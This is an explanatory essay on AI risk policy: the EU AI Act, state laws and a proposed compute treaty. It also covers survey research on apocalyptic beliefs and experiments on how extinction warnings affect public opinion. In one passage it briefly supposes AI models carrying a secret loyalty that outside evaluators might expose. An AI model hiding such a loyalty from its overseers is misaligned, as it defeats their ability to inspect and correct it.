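The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special duties for general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects employees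 who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026) proposes three steps, according to the news agency ANI: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

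The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants much more. In 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. It would put any group of chips more powerful than about sixteen Nvidia H100 processors into monitored facilities and restrict research that could make training more efficient.

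| Measure | Who enforces it | What they watch | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | Companies' models, tests and incidents | EU lawmakers amend or repeal it |
| California and New York laws | State attorneys general | Large developers' safety plans and incident reports | State legislatures repeal them, or Congress overrides them |
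| Amodei's first step | Companies that volunteer | Work inside AI laboratories | A company withdraws |
| Draft MIRI treaty | Member states and a new international body | Chips, data centres and some research | Members withdraw or agree to end it |

None of these measures would have every user watched or abolish national governments. Thiel's remarks suggest asking whether people can refuse, leave or turn to a rival, and the European and state laws easily pass that test. The EU's Act even bans some tools a tyrant would want, including certain kinds of social scoring, and limits police use of live facial recognition. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little about the organisations best placed to seize power with AI.

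Amodei's evaluators would have no legal power by themselves, but they might make a secret loyalty or a dangerous capability harder to hide, as long as the companies didn't control what the evaluators reported. His later steps can't be judged in the same way until someone specifies who would set the pace. Companies that agreed on a pace among themselves might also use the agreement to keep out competitors, and governments would need something closer to the treaty to enforce one worldwide.

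Thiel's and Caplan's worries apply most strongly to the draft treaty. Its inspectors would visit data centres rather than private homes, but it would also restrict what scientists may investigate and publish. If training kept getting cheaper despite these restrictions, members would have to lower the limits and monitor smaller machines. Countries that refused to join would also be a problem. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A country that left such a treaty and resumed training could expect threats, so its right to leave might have little practical value.

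Baruch had the same difficulty with enforcement, but his Authority would have owned the dangerous plants and led the world in atomic research. The institute's treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so its inspectors would not have it either. An international laboratory with sole permission to build it would be much closer to the monopoly that Thiel fears, even if it employed only a few thousand people and had no army.

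### Comparing two risks

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about a particular rule. Suppose, for example, that without the rule the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent and the chance of a lasting tyranny is 1 percent. The rule would cut the chance of catastrophe to 3 percent and raise the chance of tyranny to 2 percent. Suppose also that the two outcomes can't both happen and that the rule has no other harms or benefits.

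The rule lowers the total chance of disaster from 6 percent to 5 percent. That settles the matter only for someone who thinks the two disasters equally bad. To allow for other views, give the catastrophe a badness of 100 and multiply each outcome's badness by its probability:

| Badness of lasting tyranny | Expected loss without the rule | Expected loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 4 |
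| 200 | 7 | 7 |
| 300 | 8 | 9 |

The rule is worth having if tyranny is less than twice as bad as the catastrophe. In general, such a rule is worth having if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be, is greater than the increase in the chance of tyranny, multiplied by how bad tyranny would be.

Whether tyranny could be more than twice as bad as catastrophe depends partly on which versions of the two are compared, so a speaker can get either answer by comparing the mildest version of one with the worst version of the other. Extinction would kill everyone and prevent all later generations. Many people would prefer a harsh government to that, since its subjects might still have lives worth living, but others would say that endless torture and terror would be worse than nobody existing. If the catastrophe is instead Bostrom's devastation, from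 which survivors could rebuild, a tyranny that never ended might easily be more than twice as bad.

The probabilities matter just as much. If the rule raised the chance of tyranny from 1 to 5 percent, it would be worth having only if tyranny were less than half as bad as the catastrophe. Caplan's conditional guesses imply, roughly, that going from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. A rule that made a single world government 1 percentage point more likely would therefore add about a quarter of a point. To add 4 points, it would have to make a world government about 16 points more likely, which is hard to believe of a law that requires companies in California to report accidents, but easier to believe of a treaty whose members are prepared to bomb data centres.

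Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in panic. Similarly, a rule that prevented an AI disaster would also prevent the demand for emergency powers that might follow one. But a badly designed rule could leave the technology in the hands of one government's secret programme, making both a disaster and the demand for emergency powers more likely.

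Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Caplan's estimates are unusual mainly because he wrote them down. Lawmakers can still change these quantities by giving a monitoring power an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to keep it, or by requiring inspectors from rival countries to work together. An expiry date should make tyranny less likely, but a determined minority could block the power's renewal while the danger remained.

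## How end-times beliefs affect people's response to global risks

Voters partly determine whether governments adopt measures like these, and many voters already have beliefs about how the world will end. Psychologists and political scientists have surveyed Americans to see whether people with such beliefs are more or less willing to act against dangers such as climate change, nuclear war and AI.

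### How many people expect the end

In April 2022, Pew Research Center (2022) asked 10,156 American adults, "Do you believe we are living in the end times?" Thirty-nine percent said yes and 58 percent said no. Majorities of evangelical Protestants (63 percent) and members of historically Black Protestant churches (76 percent) said yes, compared with 27 percent of Catholics and 23 percent of people with no religion.

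In the same survey, only 10 percent of adults thought Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, so at least 29 percent think these are the end times but don't confidently expect to see him return.

For *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologists Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan (2026) asked people whether the world would end within their lifetime. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime*, reports that 28.9 percent agreed and applies the figure to both Americans and Canadians. But *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a release from UBC Psychology, where Billet began the work, gives it for the American sample only. The team recruited that sample for religious variety, which makes it useful for comparing groups but a less reliable guide to the whole country than Pew's sample.

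Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilization, and others the physical destruction of the Earth. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites two studies in which researchers asked specifically about extinction. A slight majority of people thought it would never happen, and most of the others put it at least 500 years away. Many people who expect the world to end in their lifetime are therefore probably not predicting an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

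### The Billet study

Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team suspected that this combined people with very different expectations, as Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, explains. In six pilot studies, with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States, they developed a questionnaire of 25 items that measures five things:

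- how soon the end will come
- how far humans will cause it (the researchers' term is "anthropogenic")
- how far God or another supernatural force will cause it ("theogenic")
- how much influence the respondent personally has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

The questions about human and divine causes are separate, so someone can score high on both. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five measures, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). Among the Christian groups, evangelicals scored highest on believing that the end is near, that it has divine causes and that it will turn out well. People without a religion scored lowest on the first two of these beliefs, but were about as likely as everyone else to think humans could bring about the end.

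The main survey followed in mid-2025, with 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The team preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. This makes it harder to search for an impressive result afterwards and present it as the one they expected.

After completing the questionnaire, each participant read about one randomly assigned kind of risk: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental (natural disasters), geopolitical (nuclear war), societal (a pandemic) or technological (AI and disinformation). Participants then rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, namely spending 10 percent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, or overthrowing the government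 and the social order.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a risk, so people couldn't choose the one they already cared about most. They did not assign beliefs, however, so the study is still correlational. If the five groups were about the same size, only about 280 people answered about technology, and their answers covered disinformation as well as AI, so the study provides little evidence about AI alone.

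These were the main results:

| Belief | What tended to go with it |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Rating the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Rating the risk as more severe |
| God will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| The respondent has some influence over it | More tolerance of risk, and more support for extreme action |
| It will ultimately be good | More tolerance of risk, and more support for extreme action |

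*Apocalypse now*, a release from the School of Social Ecology at UCI, Billet's current university, adds that people who thought the end was both near and caused by humans supported more extreme action. Petrova links belief in a human cause only to greater perceived risk.

According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 percent in how much risk they would tolerate. Those are respectable shares for an attitude survey, but they leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Using these beliefs to guess people's severity ratings would make the errors only about 8 percent smaller, on average, than guessing the average rating for everyone.

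StudyFinds misleadingly compares these numbers with a figure of under 6 percent for political conservatism. That figure is the share of variation in people's end-of-world beliefs that conservatism explained, not the share of variation in their responses to risk. A better comparison comes from the researchers' own model, where end-of-world beliefs were among the strongest predictors alongside political orientation, cultural worldview, personal experience of the risk and community norms. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies.

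Part of this pattern is close to true by definition, because anyone who thinks humans will soon destroy the world must think at least one human-made danger is severe. Worry about a particular danger could also lead to the belief, as when someone frightened by reading about AI concludes that people will soon end the world. The result about God is more informative, because a person can believe that God will end the world and still support spending money on pandemics.

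### Two respondents

Suppose two participants, Ruth and Carl, both read about technological risks. Ruth, who has no religion, expects people to wreck civilization within her lifetime, perhaps with AI, and doesn't think anything good will follow. Carl, an evangelical, expects God to end the world in his lifetime and replace it with a better one. Neither feels able to influence what happens.

Some people believe that the end is near and that humans will cause it. They will probably rate global risks as severe and be more willing than most people to support drastic measures.

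Carl's response is harder to predict. Because he thinks the end is near, he too will probably see the danger as severe. His expectation of a better world suggests that he will tolerate more risk. His beliefs lead to conflicting predictions about his support for extreme action. Belief in a divine cause is associated with less support, while believing that the end is near or welcome is associated with more. Carl could easily be more willing than the average American to accept martial law. The result about God implies only that a twin who agreed with Carl about everything except God's role would probably support extreme action more than Carl does.

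Voters who believe in biblical prophecy may still care about AI risk, depending largely on what else they believe about the end times.

### Why would anyone who welcomes the end try to prevent it?

The researchers said they found this part of the results puzzling. As a partial explanation, Billet told DW that people who think they have a role to play, and that a utopia will follow, can put up with threats that others find distressing.

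*Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies in which Uri Lifshin and colleagues gave people an article predicting the end of the world. Those who believed in an immortal soul accepted it more readily than those who didn't, apparently because they expected to survive the end in some form. Believers and non-believers were about equally likely to accept an unrelated scientific article, so the difference was not simply due to believers trusting science more.

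This could explain the tolerance of risk but not the support for extreme action, which may reflect how the researchers measured it. One of the three extreme actions was overthrowing the government and the social order. A person who expects a better world to follow the collapse of this one might like that idea for its own sake, regardless of its effect on pandemics. Researchers could check by analysing the three actions separately. If such people want upheaval, those who welcome the end should be more likely to support overthrowing the government, but not particularly more likely to support spending 10 percent of GDP.

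The same three actions bear on Peter Thiel's claim that people who fear Armageddon will hand over power to whoever promises to prevent it. People who thought the end was near were more willing to support these actions, which included martial law. This is some evidence for his claim, but not much, because the actions also included a big research budget, which threatens nobody's freedom. All three were also national, and respondents gave up nothing by ticking a box in a survey.

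### The Second Coming and climate policy

Before Billet's work, the best-known study of this kind was *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future* (2013), in which the political scientists Barker and Bearce investigated why Americans supported government action on climate change less than existing theories predicted. Their data probably came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, which lists an earlier version of the paper, *End Times Theology, The Shadow of the Future, and American Exceptionalism regarding Global Climate Change* (2011), among its publications.

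They explained the result by "relative sociotropic time horizons", meaning how far ahead people look when they weigh costs and benefits for society as a whole. For example, a policy might cost $100 now and prevent $10 of damage a year, starting in 30 years. Ignoring interest, someone who expects society to last another century counts $700 in benefits. Someone who expects it to last 35 years counts only $50, and can reasonably oppose the policy while caring just as much about other people.

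Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy* quotes Barker and Bearce as finding that belief in the Second Coming lowered the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on climate change "by more than 12 percent". If 40 percent of comparable non-believers strongly agreed, about 28 percent of believers would do so if the drop is in percentage points, or about 35 percent if it is relative. Barker and Bearce also looked at attitudes to other policies, which is a sensible check because a short time horizon should matter most for policies whose benefits take decades to arrive.

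"End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future ..." argues that end-times beliefs could have large political effects. In its 2006 sample, 76 percent of Republicans believed in the Second Coming (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, 2013). It also points out that the Senate filibuster and the Electoral College often let a minority block what most people want (reported in Nature World News, 2013).

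Billet's results seem to contradict the explanation that people care less when they expect a shorter future, because those who expect the end soon supported more action. Billet says that these believers "care deeply".

The two studies may still be compatible, because believing in the Second Coming isn't the same as expecting it soon. In Pew's survey, 55 percent of Americans believed that Jesus would return someday, more than five times the share who thought he would probably return in their lifetime. Barker and Bearce may therefore have been measuring a belief that God controls the end, which Billet's team also linked to less support for action. If so, Barker and Bearce were right that these believers support climate policy less, but wrong about the reason. The two teams also asked about very different kinds of action, government action on climate change in one case and martial law in the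 other.

A churchgoer called "Julie", whom a researcher interviewed for Religion Dispatches, shows how end-times beliefs might affect someone's response to a global risk. She didn't want polar bears to die, but thought their plight was "a part of the world coming to an end like it's supposed to". She added that there was nothing people could really do about it, and neither remark was about how soon the world would end.

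Some Christians reject this whole line of research. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation* calls it absurd to conclude that people who expect Jesus to return don't care about future generations. Barker and Bearce's conclusion was somewhat narrower. They found a difference in average support for climate action, which is consistent with a great many believers wanting it.

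### Separating religion from party

Pew Research Center asked about the end times partly to find out whether people's answers were related to their views on the environment, and it found a modest relationship. Its report *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* describes people who think we are in the end times as "somewhat less likely" to consider climate change a serious problem. Among those people, 51 percent called climate change extremely or very serious, compared with 62 percent of those who don't think we are in the end times. These figures come from Beliefnet, which states the first one backwards.

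Party affiliation alone could produce a gap of that size, even if end-times belief made no difference. In a hypothetical example, 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans think climate change is very serious, whatever they believe about the end times. Republicans make up 60 percent of end-times believers and 40 percent of everyone else, and the rest of each group are Democrats. In that case, 50 percent of believers and 60 percent of the others would call climate change very serious, a 10-point gap due entirely to party.

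Party affiliation probably accounts for much of the gap in climate concern between more and less religious Americans. Of highly religious Americans, 42 percent call climate change extremely or very serious, compared with 72 percent of the least religious, but highly religious people are also more likely to be Republicans. Alper (2022) concludes in *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* that party, not religion, is the main driver of Americans' views on the climate. Alper told Grist that even within the same religious group, Republicans are far less likely than Democrats to call climate change serious.

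Members of historically Black Protestant churches offer the clearest evidence that belief in the end times doesn't have to reduce concern about climate change. Of all the groups Pew reports, they are the most likely to think we are in the end times (76 percent), yet 68 percent of them call climate change extremely or very serious, twice the share of evangelicals (34 percent). They also mostly vote for Democrats, which fits Alper's conclusion.

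Theology still matters. Twenty-nine percent of evangelicals told Pew that climate change is not a serious problem because God is in control of the climate, while 15 percent said it isn't happening. But evangelicals also gave reasons that have little to do with theology. Thirty-four percent said there were much bigger problems in the world, and 56 percent thought the United States was extremely or very likely to overreact with many unnecessary environmental regulations. Belief in God's plan can also support concern for the environment. Good Faith Media's *Political Affiliation More Influential Than Religion on Environmental Views* (2022) notes that 92 percent of highly religious Americans agree that God gave people a duty to protect the Earth.

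Controlling for political party doesn't completely separate religion's influence from that of politics. If people choose a party partly because of their religion, controlling for party removes some of religion's real influence. But if people adjust their religious views to suit their party, leaving party out overstates religion's influence. Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether people's religious views or their party came first.

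Studies outside this small group haven't settled the question. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national paper on how people perceive climate risk, calls the evidence on eschatology "mixed" and cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who thought of the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than outright destruction. Billet's team surveyed only Christian, Jewish, Muslim and nonreligious people in the United States and Canada, and tested the connection between end-times beliefs and risk only in the United States. Their results may not apply to people who think of time as a cycle, as many Hindus and Buddhists do.

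### An experiment that could show cause

To find out whether end-times beliefs affect people's choices, researchers would have to change the beliefs of some randomly chosen participants and see whether their choices changed too. This is difficult because people don't give up such fundamental beliefs during a short survey.

*The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs, attitudes, and behaviors* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world correlated with how they responded to a pandemic. When the researchers tried to shift those beliefs experimentally, the responses didn't change, perhaps because the beliefs don't cause the responses or because the attempts were too brief to shift the beliefs. In the master's thesis *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism (Imminent & Prepping Beliefs)*, Good (2026) tried to influence belief in an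 imminent end by changing how people thought about events and goals, and found no significant effect.

Lifshin's team had more success by asking some participants to think about living on through their achievements and reputation, which the world's end would wipe out. Among participants who believed in a soul, those who had done this were less inclined to agree with the article predicting the end of the world. But the four studies in Levesque's account with published group sizes had between 74 and 144 participants, and they measured agreement with an article, not support for a policy.

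and they measured agreement with an article, not support for a policy.

A better experiment would last longer and take place in churches, where people already think about such questions. Researchers could work with churches whose members are undecided. Many people are, since 32 percent of American adults told Pew that Jesus will return but that nobody can know what will happen first. The researchers would randomly assign each congregation to spend several weeks studying passages that emphasise human responsibility for the future, passages that emphasise God's control over it, or something unrelated. The pastors would teach only what their churches already accept, so the experiment would not require deception.

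A separate organisation could survey the members a month later, so that they didn't feel they had to please the pastor. It would first check whether their beliefs had changed, then ask about both ordinary measures, such as safety tests for AI models, and extreme ones. Suppose that, compared with the unrelated course, the course on God's control raised belief that God will cause the end by half a point on a seven-point scale and lowered support for safety tests by a tenth of a point. Each point of belief would then appear to lower support by a fifth of a point (0.1 ÷ 0.5). That calculation works only if the course affected support through the belief alone. If a pastor also criticised regulation, for example, the estimate would include the effect of that criticism.

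The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, more than Billet's whole main survey, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A difference that small could still matter in a close vote. The estimate assumes that researchers can assign people individually. Assigning entire congregations would require even more people, because members of the same church tend to think alike.

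## How doomsday messages affect belief and credibility

Short experiments have done little to change people's basic beliefs about the world. It is easier to change what they think about a particular danger, so the wording of a warning matters.

A warning can affect people's attention, their belief in the risk, their support for a policy against it, and their trust in the speaker. It may raise one of these and lower another. Someone might watch a film about nuclear war to the end and come away thinking that war is more likely than she had thought, but also that no treaty could prevent it and that the director was trying to manipulate her.

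Two experiments unrelated to AI risk found that making a danger feel closer did not always clearly raise support for policies to address it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to write stories, with help from an AI system, about their own lives after cuts to medical training grants or a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The stories made both dangers feel much closer, by 0.80 standard deviations for the grants and 0.90 for the satellites. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The researchers changed their questions between the experiments, which may explain part of that difference.

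### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in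 subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact they would have. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. "Uncertain" means the effect could easily be due to chance once the researchers accounted for having registered 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
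| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the effect was weaker and uncertain in Study 3, which used a ten-point scale. The drop of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in Study 3, the largest of the three studies, where people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

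This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, at least in the minutes after they read a few headlines. Hoes said in a University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

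Critics also worry about how extinction warnings affect institutions. A person can rate both bias and extinction at 8 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between the two subjects. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments leave open how such warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. To find out, researchers would have to compare measures such as grants and hearings before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

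To show that extinction warnings increased investment in AI, researchers would need to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the technology. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms, but it doubts that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the fear.

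### What warnings about AI change

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading it all, people thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. The researchers only compared answers from before and after the reading, and they asked different questions about testing each time, which may explain some of the drop in confidence.

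The fall in confidence is awkward for anyone who wants governments to require safety tests, because a reader could finish such an article more worried about AI but less convinced that the proposed law would help.

In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, the other 718 participants read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, or in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions, which suggests that the substance of a warning matters more than its style.

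A live event moved people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The median attendee's estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered it. Only 89 people completed both surveys, and they weren't typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. It's also unclear whether the experts had firmer opinions or had noticed weaknesses that the newcomers missed.

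Messages about extinction do worse when the aim is to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which of six themes would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, although existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger unconnected to their own experience.

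This method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the extinction messages persuaded nobody. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues. They ran the survey in October 2025, before the Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a real incident to describe.

In late July 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of, and found it much more persuasive. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script,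 and focus groups are small, so the result at best suggests that the attack made the difference.

Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the July groups also supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a way to shut a system down in a crisis. If this holds more widely, campaigners for such rules may not need to persuade people that AI could end the world.

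None of these researchers compared a religious warning with a secular one, so their results can't show how Thiel's talk of the Antichrist affects his listeners. The finding that style matters little may not apply to his language, because calling someone a servant of the Antichrist is also an accusation.

### Older evidence from climate and health

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings about the climate can backfire with people who believe the world is basically just. Such people find it hard to accept that innocent children will suffer for what earlier generations did, so they may reject the warning.

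Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students at Berkeley an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Strong believers in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the bleak ending, but not after the hopeful one. Before showing a frightening video to 45 people in a second experiment, the researchers prompted some of them to think of the world as just. Those people were then more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their emissions. Both samples were small, and the effect depended on people's belief in a just world.

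In a far larger test, published in 2024 as *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented bleak facts about climate change to provoke negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention. The largest gains in belief and policy support were much smaller and came from other interventions. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 percent, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 percent.

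None of the 11 interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and the bleak message led them to do less, though some of them may have been tired by then. Yet people shared the bleak message more than any of the others, so a campaigner who judged the messages by sharing alone would have thought it the best.

Fear works better in messages about health. The 2015 meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear*, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61 percent of people who saw one would score above the average for those who didn't. The researchers found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired. It worked better when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended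 action and that it would help. It also worked better for single actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits.

An ordinary person has no way to prevent superintelligence that compares to a smoker quitting smoking. The closest option is supporting a law or treaty, so this evidence suggests that a warning about AI would work better if it named one and explained how it would reduce the danger. The Doomsday packet did roughly the opposite by lowering people's confidence in testing.

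### Certainty and false alarms

Some speakers may sound more certain than they are because they fear that admitting doubt will lose them the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Admitting uncertainty about a figure lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The figures were routine statistics such as unemployment, and admitting uncertainty about existential risk might lower trust more. Still, the result gives researchers some reason to say "between 5 and 20 percent" rather than "we are all going to die".

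A speaker can lose trust when a predicted disaster doesn't come. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, then called it off and threatened them again. They reacted with less fear the second time. Breznitz called this loss of credibility the false-alarm effect.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes and found that more people died where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. They couldn't randomly assign false alarms, so other differences between places may explain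 part of this association.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list damage to discussion of existential safety among the social conditions that could make an AI disaster more likely, and they count alarmism as one cause of that damage. They also think sensational media reports, which borrowed from science fiction, had put some academics off the subject.

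Breznitz's volunteers heard every threat from the same experimenter, whereas warnings about AI come from many unconnected people. The public may not keep track of who predicted what. If it doesn't, a careful researcher can lose credibility because of someone else's exaggeration, and the person who exaggerated bears only part of the loss.

The Doomsday Clock is a good test case. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced it in 1947 to represent how close humanity is to destroying itself, and set it at seven minutes to midnight. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the *Bulletin* moved it back to 17 minutes. In January 2026 it stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been.

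The clock has never produced a false alarm in Breznitz's sense, because it gives no date for midnight. It represents experts' judgement of the present danger, and people can be in great danger for decades without coming to harm. But someone who has heard since childhood that midnight is minutes away may well react like one of his volunteers. The *Bulletin* has also left itself little room to move the hand closer to midnight. It moved the hand by seven minutes at once in 1991, but by only 15 seconds in total from January 2020 to January 2026, and it has never defined what a second means as a probability. The clock also doesn't track crises as they happen, and it stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis.

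To test whether the clock's history hurts its credibility, researchers could show some randomly chosen people the latest setting, others the latest setting along with all the earlier ones, and others neither. Comparing the groups would show whether the false alarms lower trust in the *Bulletin* without changing how dangerous people think nuclear weapons are. A project at ORI, an American research institute, could include tests of this kind. According to ORI's *The End of the World*, the project will run surveys and message experiments on extinction and other global catastrophes until April 2028.

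### Why one resignation spread so widely

Jacob Coxon posted his warning about extinction on September 8, 2026, the day he left Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported that the post had 169 million views five days later. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes these comparisons and points out that more senior people, including Geoffrey Hinton, had already said much the same thing.

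One possible reason is that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and another Anthropic researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. A company would normally play down such an accusation, so these replies made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled employee.

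Coxon also gave up money. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, most employees who left earlier had stayed for years and cashed out first. Coxon's sacrifice makes it harder to call his warning a sales pitch, though he still holds OpenAI stock. The news that he had given up his shares came out the day after his posts, so it can't explain why they began to spread.

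Public attitudes had also changed. Lichtenberg notes that in early 2026 most Americans came to oppose new data centres, which many blame for higher electricity bills. In July, after the incident at OpenAI, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Coxon therefore addressed people who already had a reason to dislike the industry and a recent example of what could go wrong.

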